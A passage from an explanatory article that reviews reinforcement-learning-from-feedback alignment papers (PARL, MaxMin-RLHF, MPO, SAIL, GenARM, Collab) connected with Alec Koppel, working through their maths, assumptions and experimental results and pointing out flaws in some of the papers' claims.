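3. Combine this with the direct effect of the reward parameters to get the gradient of the designer's objective, and move the parameters a small step along it.

Step 2 uses the fact that the slope of V is zero at the agent's best choice and must stay zero as *x* changes. In the one-number case this gives

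dθ\*/dx = −(∂²V/∂x∂θ) / (∂²V/∂θ²).

In the example above, the result is −1/(−1) = 1, as it should be when θ = x. For a real policy, the denominator becomes the Hessian, a matrix with an entry for every pair of policy parameters, and the algorithm has to invert it. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion entries.

The printed formula for the Hessian, which averages over runs of the current policy, also omits the term for how changing the policy's parameters changes which runs occur. This dependence is much like the one the paper's method is meant to restore. The algorithm as printed would therefore not follow the exact gradient even with unlimited data.

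### What the theorem requires

The convergence theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the rewards, the policy and the designer's gradient change smoothly. Its most demanding assumptions concern the agent's problem. The agent must have a single best policy, and its objective must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which means that the objective's slope can be small only when the policy is nearly optimal. This condition rules out local maxima that are not globally optimal. The eigenvalues of the objective's Hessian must also stay away from zero so that the algorithm can invert the Hessian.

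Chakraborty and colleagues restrict the policy to a table or a softmax to get a unique optimum. They cite the 2019 paper by Kaiqing Zhang, Koppel and colleagues to show that, without this restriction, policy gradients are guaranteed to find only an approximate local optimum. But an ordinary softmax policy doesn't meet the conditions for a unique optimum either. Different parameters can give the same policy, so the objective is flat in some directions and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

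Later work by others loosens these requirements. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) addresses PARL's problem with a "soft" objective, which rewards some randomness in the policy, making the best policy unique. *Principled Penalty-Based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* replaces the requirement that the agent's policy be optimal with a penalty for falling short. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows the agents to have several best policies, so the designer can't be sure which one they will follow.

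Under PARL's assumptions, the average squared length of the designer's gradient over T reward updates is at most a constant divided by T. The method is therefore guaranteed to approach a stationary point, which may not be the best reward. The abstract describes the result as a bound on sample complexity, but the proof assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, which in practice must be estimated from runs. The bound therefore applies to the number of reward updates and does not measure how much experience or how many human comparisons each one needs. The number of policy steps per update, K, also grows during training, so later updates take more computation than earlier ones.

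### The tests

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, opening a door with a robot arm, and pressing a button with a robot arm. They compared it with PEBBLE, a leading method for learning from preferences, and with a version of PEBBLE that adds SURF, a technique for using unlabeled data. They also trained a policy directly on the true reward to show how well an agent could do with perfect information. They averaged each result over five runs with different random seeds.

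A-PARL came close to the policy trained on the true reward sooner than either competitor, and needed up to 63 percent fewer samples. After 500,000 steps on the door task, it had learned to open the door, while PEBBLE's arm got stuck. The researchers checked this by watching the arm move, since a policy can score well under a faulty reward model without doing the task.

These gains are large, but the feedback came from programs instead of people. Each simulated teacher compared runs using the true reward, with some added mistakes, randomness and short-sightedness. The tests therefore measure how quickly a method recovers a reward that is already exactly defined. People's preferences may not fit an exact reward, and different people may want different things. None of the tests involved language models, which the group took up in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF and SAIL.

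## Aligning language models with people who disagree

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, as if all raters had the same preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (ICML 2024) examined how this affects people with unusual preferences. Chakraborty led the paper jointly with Jiahao Qiu of Princeton, and their co-authors included Koppel, Bedi, Huang, Manocha and Mengdi Wang.

### How one reward model averages its raters

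In a hypothetical example, 90 percent of raters prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 10 percent prefer A with probability 0.2. The average probability across all raters is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a preference probability *p* to a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)).

| Raters | Probability of preferring A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
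|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Minority (10%) | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Everyone pooled | 0.83 | 1.59 |

The learned reward has the wrong sign for the minority. More data would not help, because 0.83 is the correct average.

The next stage of RLHF can make this worse. It maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the language model before this stage, the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the new model π has moved from it, and β is the price of moving. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(reward/β). If the original model writes A and B equally often, the trained model writes A 83 percent of the time when β is 1, and 96 percent of the time when β is 0.5. A model trained for the minority alone would write A 20 percent and 6 percent of the time.

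### The "impossibility" theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's alignment gap as the score of the best model for that group minus the score of the model trained on the pooled reward, with both scored by the group's own reward. Their theorem puts a floor under the gap:

gap ≥ λ/(64β²L) · ε(1 − η)/D².

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and ε is how much further the group's preferences lie from those of a chosen second group than any other group's do. D limits the size of the reward model's features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L limits how steeply log-probabilities can change. A group therefore loses more when its preferences are more unusual and when it supplies less of the data.

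With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences, 0.7 in the example, so ε(1 − η) is 0.63 for the minority and 0.07 for the majority. These are exactly the distances from the pooled figure of 0.83 to the minority's 0.2 and the majority's 0.9.

The printed bound is too strong because the proof reaches a squared distance between reward parameters, but the authors then substitute ε(1 − η) without squaring it. Squaring it lowers the minority's figure from 0.63 to 0.40 and the majority's from 0.07 to 0.005. The lower bound stays above zero, so the qualitative conclusion still holds. The authors thank readers Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding a different bug in an earlier version.

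"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, which is a lower bound on one group's loss. The result assumes unlimited data, a reward that is linear in fixed features, a minimum probability for every response, and one group that stands clearly apart. It does not rule out a single model that everyone finds acceptable. But if two groups have different best policies, one shared model can't match both, so at least one group gets a model that falls short of its best policy. Training methods, including the paper's own remedy, can only change which group this is and how large the shortfall is.

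### Training for the worst-served group

The remedy borrows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which the authors take from the economist Amartya Sen: society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. Applied to language models, this means choosing the policy that maximizes

minimum over groups *u* of (expected reward for *u*) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The rule has a good rationale. Averaging weights each group by its share of the feedback, which may reflect who signed up to rate responses more than who will use the model. A group too small to shift the average gains almost nothing from it.

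Since developers rarely know which rater belongs to which group, the method has to find the groups first:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each presumed group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its own raters, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Check which reward model currently gives the language model the lowest average score, update the language model to raise that score, and repeat this step.

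Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models to groups whose members are unknown. The updates in step 4 use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method common in RLHF.

The clustering depends on many comparisons from each person. Suppose that in the example each rater judges only one pair, and that the two reward models are already correct. Everyone who picks B then goes into the minority's cluster, which would contain more raters from the majority (9 percent of all raters) than from the minority (8 percent).

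### What the experiments found

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated feedback favored positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and 20 percent favored short ones. Training with one reward model produced very positive reviews but ignored length, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because neither group cared about the other's criterion, so one review could please both.

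The second test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and preferences that conflict directly. GPT-4 simulated the raters, with instructions such as to prefer answers that an elementary school student could understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 66.8 percent of the first group's choices and 70.4 percent of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 71.6 and 42.0 percent. The result for the minority was worse than chance, so the sign error in the constructed example also occurred in a real reward model.

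Expectation-maximization sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table gives the win rates in percent, first for the majority and then for the minority.

| Majority / minority preference | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 |
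|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert-level | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / thorough | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Compared with the 10:1 models, MaxMin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But the MaxMin reward models came from a pool of raters split evenly between the groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. There, MaxMin's advantage for the minority is 8 points in one case and 2 to 3 in the others, and these differences can't be distinguished from chance with 50 prompts. Much of the benefit may come from balancing the data. The clustering test also used equal groups, although the method most needs to find rare ones.

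The last row is odd because no change of tone can make the same answers both friendlier and less friendly. GPT-4's judgments probably also reflected the answers' general quality.

### Objections to MaxMin

The most basic difficulty is that comparisons don't put different groups' rewards on a common scale. Centered on zero, the majority's rewards in the constructed example are 1.10 for A and −1.10 for B, and the minority's are −0.69 and 0.69. Under MaxMin, the model then writes A half the time, which gives both groups an average of zero. Adding 3 to both of the majority's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it means the minority always has the lower score. With β at 1, the model would then write A only 20 percent of the time, the same share as if the majority's rewards were ignored.

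Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out this problem in *MPO* and subtract β log E[exp(r/β)] from each reward *r*, where E is the average over the original model's responses. Any constant added to a reward then cancels, so the result in the example is always A 58 percent of the time. This makes the calculation well defined, but it can't reveal how much each group cares, because choices show how consistently people prefer A, and someone may consistently prefer something that hardly matters to them.

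Cost is their main complaint. MaxMin needs a reward model for every group, followed by reinforcement learning, which is expensive and often unstable. (They also say it needs several RLHF runs, although the published algorithm trains only one language model.) MPO, short for Mixing Preference Optimization, starts instead from one language model πₖ per preference and combines them:

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ · π₂(y | x)^λ₂ · …

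A short optimization finds the weights λₖ that solve the max-min problem. The individual models can be trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method saves on training, but all the models must stay in memory.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen 2.5-7B with three goals: helpful, harmless and humorous. A max-min method is judged by the lowest of its three win rates against the original model. With β at 0.5, this was 53.1 percent for MPO, 46.1 percent for MaxMin and 50.0 percent for Rewarded Soups, which just averages the parameters of the three specialized models. MaxMin therefore did worse than simple averaging on the measure it is meant to maximize. With β at 0.1, the lowest win rates of the three methods were within two points of one another, and all were below 50 percent. However,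 this version of MaxMin used ready-made reward models and did no clustering, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method finds groups of people.

The method also requires choosing the number of groups. Chakraborty and colleagues used two, matching how they had built their data. With too few groups, a minority falls into a larger group and its preferences are again averaged with everyone else's. With too many, each reward model has little data, and because training follows the lowest score, one badly fitted reward model can misdirect the whole language model.

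Finally, the minimum does not depend on how large each group is. In the example, the majority goes from getting A 83 percent of the time to 50 percent to accommodate a tenth of the raters, and the split would be the same for a hundredth. A cluster of careless or malicious raters would have the same influence. The egalitarian rule is most convincing when a small concession by many people spares a few a large loss, as with the movie reviews, and much harder to defend when the groups want opposite things and one is tiny.

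### SAIL: learning from the model's own responses

MaxMin takes the comparisons as given. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, returned to PARL's bilevel problem, in which the comparisons change with the model, but avoided inverting a Hessian, which is hopeless with billions of parameters. In RLHF, the inner problem has the known solution given above, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy:

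r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the last term. Substituting the rest into the reward model's objective leaves a single problem in which only the language model is trained. DPO uses the same substitution on a fixed dataset. SAIL adds a gradient term for the effect of each update on the responses the model will write next.

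New responses need new labels, and human labels are expensive. SAIL can therefore take some labels from the preferences implied by the model's own probabilities and the rest from preferences estimated on the original dataset. Training the model on its own labels could reinforce its mistakes.

The SAIL paper tests three variants of its method on Llama-3 8B. GPT-4 compared the model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. DPO won 39.1 percent of the time. SAIL won 50.4 percent when the model wrote and labeled its own responses, and 47.2 percent when a separate reward model labeled them. When the model only relabeled existing responses, SAIL won 36.4 percent, less than DPO, although the paper's conclusion says all three variants beat it. In tests on a smaller model, the two better variants took 86 and 189 percent more training time than DPO. The main experiments leave out other online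 methods, so they show the value of fresh responses more clearly than the value of the extra gradient term.

Other researchers have since developed some of the theory. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the first convergence guarantees for SAIL's single-level objective, with KL regularization added. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with unreliable feedback by training against the worst preferences within a fixed distance of the assumed ones.

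### GenARM: steering a frozen model

Retraining a model for every group or user is impractical. Controlled decoding avoids retraining by steering the choice of tokens as the model generates text. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), which Koppel co-authored, presents a version developed during Yuancheng Xu's internship at JPMorgan.

The difficulty is that an ordinary reward model scores finished responses, while decoding needs a score for the next token. Scoring half-written responses is inaccurate, and finishing the response for every candidate token is slow. GenARM's reward model is itself a small language model, π_r, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities, one per token. Training uses the usual comparisons. The next token then has probability proportional to

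π_base(token) · π_r(token)^(1/β).

Suppose the frozen model gives "kind" a probability of 0.4 and "cruel" 0.6, and the reward model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With β at 1, the products are 0.36 and 0.06, so "kind" has an 86 percent chance of being picked. Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can represent any preference over whole responses that an ordinary reward model can. Picking tokens one at a time only approximates the distribution in that proof.

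GenARM nearly tied with DPO when GPT-4 judged their responses to 300 prompts, winning 48 percent of the time and losing 45 percent. It generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, while Transfer-Q, which looks ahead from each candidate token, took 130.5 seconds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters could also guide a language model with 70 billion, achieving more than 70 percent of the improvement expected from training the larger model with DPO.

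GenARM suggests handling disagreement instead by letting each user change the weights of separate reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This requires no retraining, so people who disagree don't have to share a compromise. In the tests, it performed as well as running reinforcement learning separately for each setting of the weights. It doesn't help when everyone must receive the same answer, or when the developer has reason not to let users turn harmlessness down. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) develop this idea. PARM adjusts the parameters of a single reward model to the chosen weights, while GenARM combines several models.

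### Collab: choosing a model for each token

Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, combined several finished language models instead. Chakraborty did the work as an intern at JPMorgan, and Koppel was one of the two corresponding authors. It appeared at ICLR in 2025. The user supplies a target reward, and the method writes each token as follows:

1. Each model proposes ten candidates for the next token.
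2. For each candidate, the algorithm estimates the target reward that the response would earn if the same model wrote the rest of it, and subtracts a penalty for that model's distance from a reference model.
3. The candidate with the highest score joins the text, and all the models continue from there.

In one example, two models working alone both gave −10 for 10 + 10 + 10 − 30, but together they got 0. The score in step 2 is approximate because it assumes that one model will finish the response, while Collab may switch again at the next token. The theoretical guarantee also depends on the available models, since the bound on the shortfall grows with the difference between the target reward and the reward that the closest model was trained for.

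The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 1.56x in average reward" and a win-tie rate of 71.89 percent. The first figure is Collab's largest improvement over the best existing method for decoding from a single model. It does not mean that the responses were 56 percent better, because a ratio of rewards depends on where zero is set. The paper's charts set zero at the lowest reward for each dataset and 1 at Collab's average. If the 1.56 comes from that scale, the single model scored about 0.64.

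The second figure is the share of prompts in one of seven setups on which GPT-4 rated Collab's answer at least as highly as the answer from a single model, Zephyr-7B-α. Across setups and competitors, the rate ranged from 50.00 to 73.75 percent. The 50 percent rate came against a simple alternative in which each model writes a full answer and the one with the highest target reward is used. Because ties count in Collab's favor, it lost half of those comparisons and won at most half. Mixing helped most when the models differed.

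Collab leaves open whose preferences the target reward should represent. Of the four methods, only MaxMin includes a rule for settling that.

### Which views are Koppel's

Koppel led none of these four papers, and the egalitarian argument in MaxMin-RLHF is the joint work of its eight authors. As a corresponding author on Collab, Koppel is more closely tied to its technical claims, but Collab takes no position on whose values should prevail. GenARM and Collab both carry a notice that they are not products of JPMorgan's Research Department. Collab, from March 2025, is Koppel's latest known alignment paper, and Koppel has made no known personal statement on AI risk or governance.
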